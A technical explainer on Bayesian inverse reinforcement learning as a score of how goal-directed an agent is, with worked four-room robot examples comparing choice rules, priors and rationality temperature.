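# Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with simplicity priors as a measure of goal-directedness

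## What the estimator does and the ideas behind it

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (Bayesian IRL) infers an agent's goals from its actions. An observer lists the goals the agent might have, gives each a prior probability, and models how an agent with each goal would behave. Bayes' rule then uses the actions to update the probability of each goal. The calculation also produces the probability of the actions averaged over the listed goals. If this is much higher than the probability of the same actions under a goal-free explanation, goals help explain the agent's behavior. The size of this improvement is a candidate measure of how goal-directed the agent is.

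The running example is a robot that starts in a hallway with four doors and enters one of four rooms, A, B, C or D, after which someone carries it back to the hallway. After ten rounds it has entered A eight times, B once, C once and D never, a tally of (8,1,1,0). A second robot in the same setup produces (3,3,2,2). Most people would say that the first robot is trying to reach something in room A, and would hesitate to say anything like that about the second. The estimator is meant to express this difference as a number.

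### Rewards, policies and Q-values

IRL models the world as a Markov decision process (MDP), a framework it takes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to act from rewards. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, whatever happened before. In the example, the hallway and the four rooms are states, and each action available in the hallway is going through one of the four doors.

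A reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to each state-action pair, and the agent is supposed to accumulate as much reward as it can. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) uses a simpler reward that depends only on the state, because IRL problems usually provide little information about the value of individual actions and a richer reward function could overfit. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s.

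Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, the agent's total is

R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

so that with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 three steps from now adds 0.9³ = 0.729. The Q-value of an action is the total an agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. A step towards a distant goal can have a high Q-value although it brings no reward itself, which is why a model of goal pursuit works with Q-values and not with immediate rewards. In the four-room example the distinction disappears. Each round ends when the robot enters a room, so the Q-value of a door is simply the reward in the room behind it.

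### From behaviour back to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward. Ng and Russell gave the problem its standard formulation in machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They wanted to model how humans and animals learn, and to find rewards from which a machine could learn to behave well in some domain. They also remarked, in a passage that reappears in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), that a reward is often "a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than the policy. For example, on a grid of 100 squares with four moves each, writing down a policy takes 300 independent probabilities, while a reward for reaching the north-east corner can be specified by naming one square.

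Behaviour does not determine a unique reward, because many reward functions can make the same policy optimal. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy. The constant reward is the worst case. If every room is worth the same, every door is an optimal choice, so (8,1,1,0), (3,3,2,2) and any other tally are all consistent with optimal behaviour. Amin and Singh also discuss this case in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). No single experiment can exclude the constant reward, because any behaviour is optimal under it, including that of an agent with a real goal.

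Different rewards that vary across states can also explain the same behavior. In a four-state MDP from Ramachandran and Amir, the agent's preferred action in state s₁ leads back to s₁ with probability 0.4 and to s₂ or s₃ with probability 0.3 each. A large reward at any one of these three states would explain the preference.

One might hope that noisy behaviour would help, since an agent who sometimes takes the second-best action reveals how close a second it was. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how far it does. Their agent gets a bonus of strength λ for keeping its choices random, so every action has some positive probability. Suppose the observer knows its policy π perfectly. Then for any choice of numbers v(s), one for each state, exactly one reward function produces that policy and has those numbers as its state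 values:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

The observer can pick each v(s) freely, so one number per state of the reward stays undetermined. On the 100-square grid, the reward has 400 entries, of which the policy fixes 300 and leaves 100 open. In the hallway, the same freedom amounts to adding a constant, so rooms worth (1,0,0,0) and rooms worth (6,5,5,5) lead to the same choices. More varied observation narrows down the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, fixes it up to a constant. Amin and Singh have a comparable result for an observer who can design the environments, but it needs strong assumptions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists these as full observability, optimal behaviour and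 perfect generalisation to new environments.

These problems matter more for identifying an agent's goal than for measuring its goal-directedness. Rewards that predict the same choices give the data the same probability, so an observer who cannot tell (1,0,0,0) from (6,5,5,5) still knows how well either of them predicts. Noise also makes the constant reward testable. An optimal agent with a constant reward may do anything, whereas a noisy agent of the kind that Cao and colleagues describe will enter each room in the hallway a quarter of the time. The tally (8,1,1,0) is evidence against that prediction.

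### Bayes' rule and the evidence

Since no single reward stands out, Ramachandran and Amir proposed to return a probability distribution over rewards. Write D for the observed actions. Bayes' rule gives

P(R | D) = P(D | R) P(R) / P(D).

P(R) is the prior, the weight the observer gives to reward R before seeing anything. P(D | R) is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with reward R would have acted as this one did. P(R | D) is the posterior, the weight R deserves afterwards. The denominator is the evidence, also called the marginal likelihood:

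P(D) = Σ P(D | R) P(R),

with the sum running over every reward on the list, or an integral in its place if the rewards form a continuum. It is, as Trotta puts it in *Bayes in the sky* (2008), a review of Bayesian methods in cosmology, the average of the likelihood under the prior.

Because the evidence is an average over the prior, a model gets high evidence only if it puts much of its prior weight on rewards that predict the data well. For this reason, *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (2021) treats the prior as no less important than the likelihood, and warns that even strongly informative data do not remove the prior's influence on the evidence.

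A model's evidence means little on its own, because any model will give a particular sequence of ten choices among four rooms a tiny probability. Even blind guessing gives it 1/4¹⁰, about one in a million. The interpretable quantity is the ratio of two models' evidences, called the Bayes factor. People usually take its logarithm, here in nats (natural-log units), so a Bayes factor of 1 becomes 0 and a factor of 10 becomes 2.3. The Jeffreys scale, the conventional scale from weak to strong evidence, is also logarithmic, and Trotta notes that each level requires roughly ten times as much support as the one below.

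Standard Bayesian IRL does not compute the evidence. Ramachandran and Amir observe that this normalising constant is hard to calculate and that their sampling algorithm can do without it, since it needs only ratios of posterior probabilities. They use the posterior to estimate the reward and to learn to act as the expert does. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the same formula and uses the posterior to train an apprentice policy and to choose which demonstration to request next. Both works try to infer which reward the agent has, taking for granted that it has one. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, point out that inferring a system's intentions does not show whether it is an agent in the first place, and they adapt Bayesian IRL to address that question.

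### Why prediction might count as having a goal

The idea that justifies this move comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who introduced it in *Intentional Systems* (1971). His *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes several strategies for predicting a system. From the physical stance, we work out what the laws of physics will do to its parts. From the design stance, we assume it will work as its makers intended, as we do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett's thesis is that any system this last strategy reliably predicts has beliefs and desires, "whatever its innards" (*Precis of the intentional stance*, 1988), and that there is nothing more to having them.

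Dennett himself raised the objection that his strategy fits even the lectern in his lecture room. If we suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. He answered that nobody gains any predictive power this way, because everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing and tailored the desire to fit. So the test has to be how much better the goal explanation predicts than whatever the observer could have used without it, rather than how accurate it is. A Bayes factor provides this kind of comparison between two models.

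Dennett wrote that one starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as circumstances dictate. The statistical version does this with a single adjustable number for how reliably the agent picks good actions. In Dennett's account, the intentional stance also seldom predicts one exact action. In chess, for example, it narrows the legal moves to a handful that have anything to be said for them. Using probabilities lets the statistical version count this as partial success.

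MacDermott, Fox and colleagues turned the idea into a formula in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). They write that IRL identifies which goal a system is optimising, while they measure to what extent it is optimising one. In their example, a mouse goes towards a piece of cheese with probability 0.8 and away from it otherwise. The best-fitting model of a fallible cheese-seeker gives the mouse's moves an average log-probability of −0.50 per decision, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that never errs would score 0.69.

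Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that any measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They argue that such a measure shows only how well a formal model fits the system. If the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good, so wandering looks the same as searching. A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues gives such a mouse a score of zero, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours tie. They put more weight on the question of what counts as the goal, since the mouse might want this cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) give them some support in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, which proves that every system can be interpreted as having goals and beliefs, if only trivially.

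Dennett gave a partial answer in 1981. The observer decides whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work is "perfectly objective". The same holds for the estimator. Once the observer has fixed the list of goals, the model of choice and the rival explanation, anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same result. Whether the mouse wants this cheese or any cheese also matters less than it seems to, because two goals that predict the same moves fit its behaviour equally well. But Rajcic and Søgaard are right about the choice of inputs, because observers who choose differently will get different scores for the same mouse, sometimes very different ones.

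### The first calculation

For the four-room example, suppose the list of goals contains four rewards, each of which makes a different room worth 1 and the others worth 0, and each has a prior of 1/4. The robot follows the Boltzmann rule, choosing an action with probability proportional to exp(β × its Q-value). The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the robot favours better options. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at large β it almost always picks the best. With β = 1, the room worth 1 has weight e and each of the others has weight 1, so the robot enters its favoured room with probability e/(e + 3) = 0.475 and each other room with probability 1/(e + 3) = 0.175.

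If the reward is in A, the first robot's ten choices have probability 0.475⁸ × 0.175², or about 8.0 × 10⁻⁵. If it is in B, only one of the ten visits was to the favoured room, and the probability falls to 0.475 × 0.175⁹, or about 7.3 × 10⁻⁸. Here are all four cases for both robots, with each reward's posterior from Bayes' rule.

| Room worth 1 | Likelihood of (8,1,1,0) | Posterior | Likelihood of (3,3,2,2) | Posterior |
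|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.998 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.366 |
| B | 7.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.001 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.366 |
| C | 7.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.001 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.134 |
| D | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0003 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.134 |

The evidence for the goal model is the average of the four likelihoods. For the first robot that comes to 2.0 × 10⁻⁵. The uniform model, on which every room is equally likely every time, gives 1/4¹⁰ = 9.5 × 10⁻⁷. The Bayes factor is about 21 in favour of a goal, or 3.0 nats. (These are probabilities of the choices in one particular order. Counting all the orders that give the same tally would multiply both evidences by the same number and leave the ratio alone.)

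For the second robot, the evidence is 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ and the Bayes factor is 0.39, so the uniform model assigns its choices about 2.6 times as much probability. The posterior columns don't show this because posteriors always add up to 1. Someone who ran ordinary Bayesian IRL on the second robot would conclude that it probably wants A or B.

An observer who had known to consider only room A would have obtained a Bayes factor of 84 for the first robot. Spreading the prior over four rooms reduces that by nearly a factor of four. An observer who had considered only room D would have obtained 0.028 and concluded that the robot was not pursuing a goal. This is the crudest form of the dependence on ingredients that Rajcic and Søgaard criticize.

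Building such a score requires several decisions, and the example made each in the simplest way available. The first is the choice model, here the Boltzmann rule, which turns a reward into probabilities of actions. The second is β, whose value of 1 is arbitrary and looks low for a robot that went to A eight times in ten when the model expected fewer than five. The reward prior determines which goals are considered and how much weight the simple ones get. The choice of rival model matters as much. Random choice is easy to beat, and a robot with no goal but a bent wheel that pulls it towards door A would score just as well against it. The observer must also choose whether to report the Bayes factor, a probability that the system is an agent, or a gain per decision like the mouse's 0.19. Computation is trivial with four rewards but hard in an MDP of any size, where there are infinitely many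 rewards and each needs its own Q-values. The last step is to test the whole method on agents whose goals, or lack of them, the observer already knows, and check that the scores come out in the right order.

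## Modelling how actions follow from a reward

A reward predicts nothing until the observer adds a rule for how an agent with that reward chooses. The first calculation used the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, and Ramachandran and Amir built Bayesian IRL on the same rule. For an agent with reward R in state s,

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s, a, R)) / Z(s, R), with Z(s, R) = Σ exp(β Q*(s, b, R)),

where the sum runs over all the actions b available in s. Q* is the Q-value from the previous section. Ramachandran and Amir write α for β and describe it as their degree of confidence in the agent's ability to choose well. Z, the normaliser, makes the probabilities of the actions in a state add up to 1.

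The observer multiplies the probabilities of the individual choices to get the probability of a whole record of behaviour. This assumes that the agent tries to maximise its total reward, so it does not, for example, take random actions to explore. It also assumes that the agent's policy is stationary, meaning that it does not change with time or with what has happened so far. The observer has to know the transition probabilities, and using them to compute Q* assumes that the agent knows them too.

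Because the policy is stationary, the order of the choices has no effect on the likelihood. A robot that tries room C, then room B, and then goes to A eight times looks as if it searched, found something and stayed. Its choices have the same likelihood as those of a robot that goes to A eight times and then wanders off to B and C. If the agent is still learning, a calculation that ignores the order discards some of the best evidence that the agent has a goal.

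### Why the normaliser has to stay

The normaliser Z depends on the reward R, so an observer comparing two rewards cannot drop it as a shared factor. Ramachandran and Amir write the probability of each choice with its own normaliser, then combine the choices into a single expression, exp(βE)/Z, where E is the sum of the Q-values of the observed actions. However, when they prove that their sampling algorithm converges quickly, they treat Z as a constant and work with βE alone.

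The four-room example shows the damage. Take the first robot, with its tally of (8,1,1,0), and compare a reward of 1 in room A only with a reward of 1 in every room. Without the normaliser, the reward in A gets e⁸ = 2,981 and the constant reward gets e¹⁰ = 22,026, so the constant reward looks seven times better. With the normaliser, the reward in A is 84 times better. Raising the reward anywhere the agent goes always increases βE, so a sampler that uses βE alone drifts towards the highest rewards the prior allows. (The convergence proof looks repairable, because rewards as tightly bounded as the theorem requires also leave little room for Z to vary.)

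Leaving out Z distorts a goal-directedness score more than a posterior, because the score compares the goal model with a different kind of model, whose probabilities do add up to 1. If the observer leaves Z out of the first calculation, the first robot's score rises from 3.0 nats to 20.5, and the near-random robot's rises from −0.95 to 16.5, which would be overwhelming evidence of a goal. Adding 5 to the reward in every room would then raise both scores by another 50 nats without changing any of the robot's choices.

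### Three choice rules on one decision

In the original hallway the robot makes one choice per round, so several choice rules that differ in general are equivalent there. To separate them, suppose each room contains three boxes and the robot opens one after entering. In room A one box is worth 1.5 and the other two are worth 0. Each box is worth 1 in room B, 0 in room C and −3 in room D.

The Boltzmann rule values each room by its best box, so the Q-values are 1.5, 1, 0 and −3. It describes an agent that makes mistakes now but plans as if it will make none later, since room A is worth 1.5 only to a robot that is certain to open the best box.

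The maximum causal entropy rule, which MacDermott and colleagues take from Ziebart's work on IRL, replaces the maximum over later actions with a soft maximum. At the last decision, the soft Q-value is just the expected reward. Before that,

Q_soft(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) × (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q_soft(s′, b)),

where the outer sum runs over next states s′ and the inner one over the actions b available there. The agent then chooses with probability proportional to exp(β Q_soft). Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the same recursion with a discount factor in front of the outer sum and β set to 1. The soft maximum is larger than the ordinary one, and it grows with the number of good options. With β = 1, room A is worth log(e^1.5 + 2) = 1.87 and room B is worth log(3e) = 2.10. B overtakes A because every box in it is good.

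The argument for this rule rests on the principle of maximum entropy, that a modeller should assume as little as possible beyond what the hypothesis requires. MacDermott and colleagues show that, for each level of expected reward an agent could attain in an MDP, exactly one policy reaches that level while choosing as randomly as possible, and that this policy has the soft form. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) use a version in between, in which a noisy agent values a room at the average reward it will get there, given its own noise, with no bonus for variety. This makes A worth 1.04 and B worth 1.00.

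Orseau and colleagues use an ε-greedy rule instead. The agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks uniformly at random among the remaining actions. The table gives the probability of entering each room under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 and under the ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.457, chosen so that room A has the same probability under both.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
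| Boltzmann, optimal Q-values | 0.543 | 0.329 | 0.121 | 0.006 |
| Maximum causal entropy, soft Q-values | 0.364 | 0.459 | 0.169 | 0.008 |
| ε-greedy | 0.543 | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.152 |

Under the two exponential rules, mistakes that lose a lot of reward are rare, and the robot enters the harmful room D less than once in a hundred rounds. Under the ε-greedy rule all mistakes are equally likely, so the robot enters D as often as B. The scale of the reward affects the exponential rules but not the ε-greedy rule, which depends only on which action is best. For a mouse that always finds the cheese, MacDermott and colleagues calculate that doubling the utility changes the average log-probability under the plain maximum causal entropy model from −0.13 to −0.018, although the mouse has the same goal in both cases. This sensitivity to scale is one reason to fit β rather than fix it in advance.

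The choice of rule can determine whether a robot seems to have a goal. Suppose a robot enters the four rooms 3, 6, 1 and 0 times in ten rounds, and the observer knows what is in the boxes and judges the robot by its choice of rooms. Measured against random choice, the robot scores 4.4 nats under the maximum causal entropy rule and 3.3 under the Boltzmann rule. The ε-greedy rule treats the six visits to B as mistakes, so the robot scores only 0.06 nats even with the most favourable ε, 0.7.

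Orseau and colleagues do not have to pick an ε, because they average over all values from 0 to 1 with equal weight, and the average has a closed form. For T choices among four doors, one of which is best and was taken T₊ times, the likelihood is

(1/3)^(T − T₊) × 1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, T₊)],

where C(T, T₊) is the number of ways to choose T₊ items out of T. In general, each best choice contributes one over the number of best actions, and each other choice contributes one over the number of remaining actions. With this likelihood, the robot with three visits to A and six to B scores −1.0.

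In the original example, the first robot has T = 10 and T₊ = 8 if the reward is in A, so the likelihood is 1/9 × 1/(11 × 45), or 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. Averaging over the four possible rewards gives the first robot a score of 4.1 nats and the near-random robot −1.1, compared with 3.0 and −0.95 in the first calculation. When one room is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 is the same as the ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.525. The scores therefore differ only because this calculation averages over ε, while the first fixed β at 1.

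For the first robot, the closed form gives a reward in D a likelihood of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, about three times that of a reward in B, even though the robot never entered D and went to B once. This happens because the equal weighting includes values of ε above 0.75, which describe a robot that picks its best option less often than chance would. MacDermott and colleagues accept a similar result in their own measure, where the worst possible policy for a goal can be as goal-directed as the best.

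A different problem arises when all actions are tied for best. In the standard ε-greedy rule, the random action can be a best one, but Orseau and colleagues excluded best actions from the random choice so that they could do the integral. When every action is best, no action is left to receive the probability ε, so the probabilities add up to only 1 − ε. Over ten rounds in the hallway, this would make the constant reward's likelihood 11 times too low. An implementer can fix this by giving all actions equal probabilities that add up to 1 when they are all tied.

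### Errors that follow a pattern

All of these rules treat an agent's errors as random noise. An average chess player facing a grandmaster is clearly trying to win, but her errors are not random. She may fall for the same trap every time she meets it because she cannot calculate far enough ahead to see it. If walking into the trap has a Q-value 5 lower than the sound move, then with β = 1 the Boltzmann rule makes it e⁵, or about 150, times less likely. Each repetition therefore counts heavily against the hypothesis that she wants to win. The ε-greedy rule makes all bad moves equally likely, however large the blunder, but her errors cluster on moves that look good to a player of her strength.

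Chan and colleagues tested what happens when an observer mistakes systematic errors for noise. They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward. Each simulated person computed Q-values with one part of the calculation altered. Some overestimated their control over random events, some were optimists or pessimists, and some looked only a few steps ahead. The main test used 20 random MDPs with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. The observer computed the exact posterior from records of 3, 15 or 30 steps. The researchers scored this posterior by log loss, which is minus the log of the probability it gave to the true reward. An observer who started with a flat prior and learned nothing would have a log loss of log 64 = 4.16.

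An observer with the right model of a person's bias often learned more than it could have learned from a perfectly rational person. With 30 steps, every kind of bias except a distorted valuation of gains and losses was, at its best setting, more informative than perfect rationality. An observer that assumed Boltzmann choice with β = 10 did far worse, and sometimes would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior. In one grid, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because the other one lies beyond her planning horizon. The Boltzmann observer concludes that the nearby reward must be worth nearly as much as the other. In many cases, an observer that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice.

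Their driving experiment shows why inferring a reward and detecting a goal are different tasks. Simulated drivers merged into traffic under one of four possible rewards. The observer gained 0.696 nats of information about the reward, out of a possible log 4 = 1.386, from drivers who planned three steps ahead. It gained only 0.004 nats from drivers who planned seven steps ahead, because those drivers behaved in much the same way under all four rewards. The drivers who planned further ahead are hardly less goal-directed, because not knowing which reward is right barely worsens the goal model's predictions, as with the rooms worth (1,0,0,0) and (6,5,5,5).

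### How far a wrong rule can mislead

Several theoretical papers study how much error a wrong choice rule can cause in the inferred reward. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, construct small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors. They also give assumptions under which the error in the reward grows at most linearly with the error in the model of the person. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, doubt that these assumptions hold in typical cases, because one of them is that a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true in IRL problems.

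An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022), identifies which errors each choice rule tolerates when the observer has unlimited data. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice still infers a reward with the right optimal policies if the agent gives every action some probability and gives its best actions the most. An ε-greedy agent meets this condition when ε is above zero and small enough. A maximum causal entropy agent may not. In the boxes example, it is most likely to choose room B, although room A has the better box. If the inferred reward must rank all policies correctly, not only identify the best ones, the Boltzmann rule tolerates only a wrong β. A model of perfectly optimal choice tolerates no error.

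None of the standard rules is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. The 2024 paper measures the worst-case error in the inferred reward on a scale where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies identically and 0.5 means that they are nearly unrelated. An arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can put the inferred reward about 0.5 from the true one.

For example, suppose the observer assumes γ = 0.91 when the agent's discount factor is 0.90. Cao and colleagues showed that choices leave one number Φ(s) per state undetermined, so adding 0.91 Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′ doesn't change the choices the observer's model predicts. At the agent's discount factor, the same addition is equivalent to a bonus of 0.01 Φ(s′) for entering s′. If Φ is 1,000 in some state, the observer cannot tell apart two rewards that differ, for the agent,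 by a bonus of 10 for entering that state.

Such examples need unusual rewards, with huge values that almost cancel. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of possible rewards may remove them. In one case from their 2022 paper, only one transition carries any reward, so the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal, and the observer can assume the wrong one without harm. A prior that favours sparse rewards also helps, but it makes the bad cases improbable rather than impossible.

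The theorems also do not measure how well a wrong choice rule fits the agent's behaviour. Skalse and Abate assume that the observer finds a reward that reproduces the agent's policy exactly under the wrong rule, and ask how far this reward is from the true one. Under the Boltzmann rule, such a reward exists for any policy that gives every action some probability, as they point out, provided the observer allows all possible rewards. A score based only on the best-fitting reward would then never show that the choice rule was wrong. The score in the first calculation averages over a prior, so it does show this, to the extent that the prior gives the reward found under the wrong rule less weight than the true one.

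### Mistaken beliefs and the score

A false belief can lower a robot's score even if its goal and reliability stay the same. Suppose the first robot does ten rounds in its usual hallway, with the tally (8,1,1,0), and then ten in a second hallway whose doors lead to the same four rooms. It wants to reach room A, but its map of the second hallway swaps the doors to A and B, so its tally there is (1,8,1,0). If we assume β = 1, the four single-room rewards and a correct map, the score for all twenty rounds is 1.2 nats. A robot with the same goal and reliability that went to A eight times in each hallway would score 7.5, so the wrong belief lowers the score by 6.3 nats. No reward on the list can reproduce the effect of that belief, because any reward for reaching a room applies to both hallways.

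The observer can allow for mistakes by giving equal prior weight to every possible map of the second hallway. Both robots then score 6.1 nats. The confused robot's score rises, and the well-informed robot's score falls by 1.4 nats, or log 4, because the observer no longer knows which of the four doors that robot believes is the one it wants.

Wei and colleagues use a parameter λ to move between these two extremes. They infer the agent's reward together with its internal model of how the world responds to its actions. The prior on the internal model is proportional to exp(λ × the log-probability the model gives to the observed transitions). With a large λ, the prior treats the agent's model as almost certainly accurate. At λ = 0, the agent's beliefs can be anything. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) had already used the agent's choices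 as evidence about its beliefs as well as its reward, in order to estimate the dynamics more accurately from fewer observations.

Wei and colleagues warn that an observer without such a prior cannot tell a truly high reward from an agent's false optimism about reaching it, and they claim only that their prior reduces the problem. They look for the single most probable combination of reward and beliefs, because they want a policy that performs well. To score goal-directedness, the observer would have to average over all combinations. The problem with normalisers then returns, because the constant they omit by writing "proportional to" depends on λ and on the data.

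According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that an observer cannot learn both the reward and the whole choice rule from a single data set by preferring the combination that is simplest overall.

Extra freedom also makes it easier for systems without goals to score well. Suppose that the leftmost door leads to A in the first hallway and to B in the second, and that a robot with a bent wheel drifts to the left. It could make the same twenty choices as the confused robot. If the observer insists on a correct map, the drifting robot scores 1.2 nats. If the observer allows any map, it scores 6.1 and looks like a robot that wants to reach room A and has misread the second hallway. A choice rule that is too rigid therefore misses goals because of ordinary mistakes, while one that is too flexible can mistake a mechanical habit for a goal pursued under a false belief. A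 rival model in which the robot simply favours one door position separates the two robots here. With the same β and four equally likely positions, that model scores 7.5 nats against random choice, beating the goal model under either assumption about the map.

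## Setting or averaging over the rationality temperature

Most of the scores so far used β = 1, a convenient but arbitrary choice. For the first robot, the Bayes factor ranges from 195 in favour of a goal to about 1,900 against it as β varies between 0 and 10. An observer can fix β in advance, fit it to the robot's choices or average over a prior on β. To choose between these, the observer first needs to know what can be inferred about β from behaviour.

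### Why behaviour reveals only the product of β and the reward

Suppose one agent has reward R, Q-values Q* and rationality parameter β, and another has reward kR and rationality parameter β/k, for some positive number k. Multiplying the equation that defines Q* by k gives the same equation for the reward kR, because a positive factor passes through the maximum. The equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so the second agent's Q-values are kQ*. It therefore gives each action the weight exp((β/k) × kQ*) = exp(βQ*), the same as the first agent. The two agents have the same policy in every state, so no amount of behaviour can distinguish them. The maximum causal entropy rule has the same property, because (k/β) log Σ exp((β/k) × kQ) is k times (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ).

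Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, study the same problem in two-player games. In their terms, a very rational agent playing for low stakes looks just like an erratic agent playing for high stakes. An unknown β therefore leaves one more number undetermined, in addition to the one per state that Cao and colleagues found.

Fixing β therefore amounts to choosing the units of the reward. If a single room is worth 2 instead of 1 and β stays at 1, the first robot's Bayes factor rises from 21 to 159, although the robot wants the same room and has made the same choices. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) shows that when rewards are inferred, the temperature determines how far apart the highest and lowest rewards must be to explain an expert's behaviour. In the hallway, explaining why a robot enters A twelve times as often as each other room requires a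 reward gap of 2.48 at β = 1 and 24.8 at β = 0.1.

Rescaling the rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it changes the likelihood unless β is adjusted to match. Ramachandran and Amir treat β as a fixed parameter, although they note in a footnote that the probabilities should be conditioned on it too. Their proof of fast convergence requires the largest reward to shrink in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of states. They argue that this is no real restriction, because one can scale the rewards back up afterwards without changing the optimal policy. However, in the four-room example, which has five states, shrinking the rewards from 1 to 1/5 while β stays at 1 lowers the first robot's Bayes factor from 21 to 1.2. Multiplying β by five restores the 21, but it also undoes the proof's bound on the product of β, N and the largest reward.

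### Negative values of β

With a negative β, an agent favours its worst options. In the hallway, a β of −1 with a reward of 1 in room D gives the same choices as a β of 1 with a reward of −1 in room D. Both describe a robot that avoids D and doesn't care which of the other rooms it enters. For the first robot, which never entered D, the four single-room rewards give a Bayes factor of 2.4 at β = −1, which approaches 4.4 as β becomes more negative.

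This symmetry holds in every MDP under the maximum causal entropy rule, because changing the signs of both β and R changes the sign of every soft Q-value and leaves its product with β the same. Under the Boltzmann rule with optimal Q-values, the symmetry holds only when the agent makes a single decision. In the hallway with boxes, one of the three boxes in room A is worth 1.5 and the other two are worth 0. A robot with β = −1 and these rewards enters A 1.0% of the time, because its Q-values are calculated as if it will open the best box once inside. Reversing the sign of every reward and using β = 1 raises this to 4.5%, because the best box in A is now one worth 0.

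The effect of requiring β to be at least 0 depends on the list of rewards. If the list contains −R with the same prior weight as R for every reward R, the observer loses nothing, because every avoidance goal is still available with a positive β. If the list contains only the four rewards that make one room worth 1, the restriction rules out avoidance goals. This is often what the observer wants, since "the robot is trying to get to D and always fails" is a strange description of a robot that never goes there.

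MacDermott and colleagues allow the temperature to be positive or negative, and they prove that multiplying the utility by any non-zero number leaves their score unchanged. For readers who object that a system that reliably defeats a goal should not count as pursuing it, they suggest multiplying the score by −1 whenever the system does worse than random choice.

### The score as a function of β

With a reward of 1 in one room, the goal model enters that room with probability e^β/(e^β + 3) and each other room with probability 1/(e^β + 3). Averaging over the four rewards and dividing by 1/4¹⁰ gives the first robot's Bayes factor:

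4⁹ × (e^(8β) + 2e^β + 1) / (e^β + 3)¹⁰.

The three terms in the brackets come from room A, rooms B and C together, and room D. For the near-random robot, whose tally is (3,3,2,2), the brackets contain 2e^(3β) + 2e^(2β).

| β | Bayes factor, (8,1,1,0) | Bayes factor, (3,3,2,2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 21 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 159 | 0.016 |
| ln 12 = 2.48 | 195 | 0.0017 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
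| 10 | 0.0005 | 2 × 10⁻²⁵ |

At β = 0 the goal model is the uniform model, so both robots have a Bayes factor of 1. The first robot's Bayes factor peaks at the β where the model's expected share of visits to A matches the robot's eight in ten, so e^β/(e^β + 3) = 0.8 and e^β = 12. The other three rewards contribute almost nothing there. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) derives the general version of this condition for the maximum causal entropy rule. Its algorithm raises β when the demonstrator earns more of the estimated reward than the model does, and lowers it when the demonstrator earns less.

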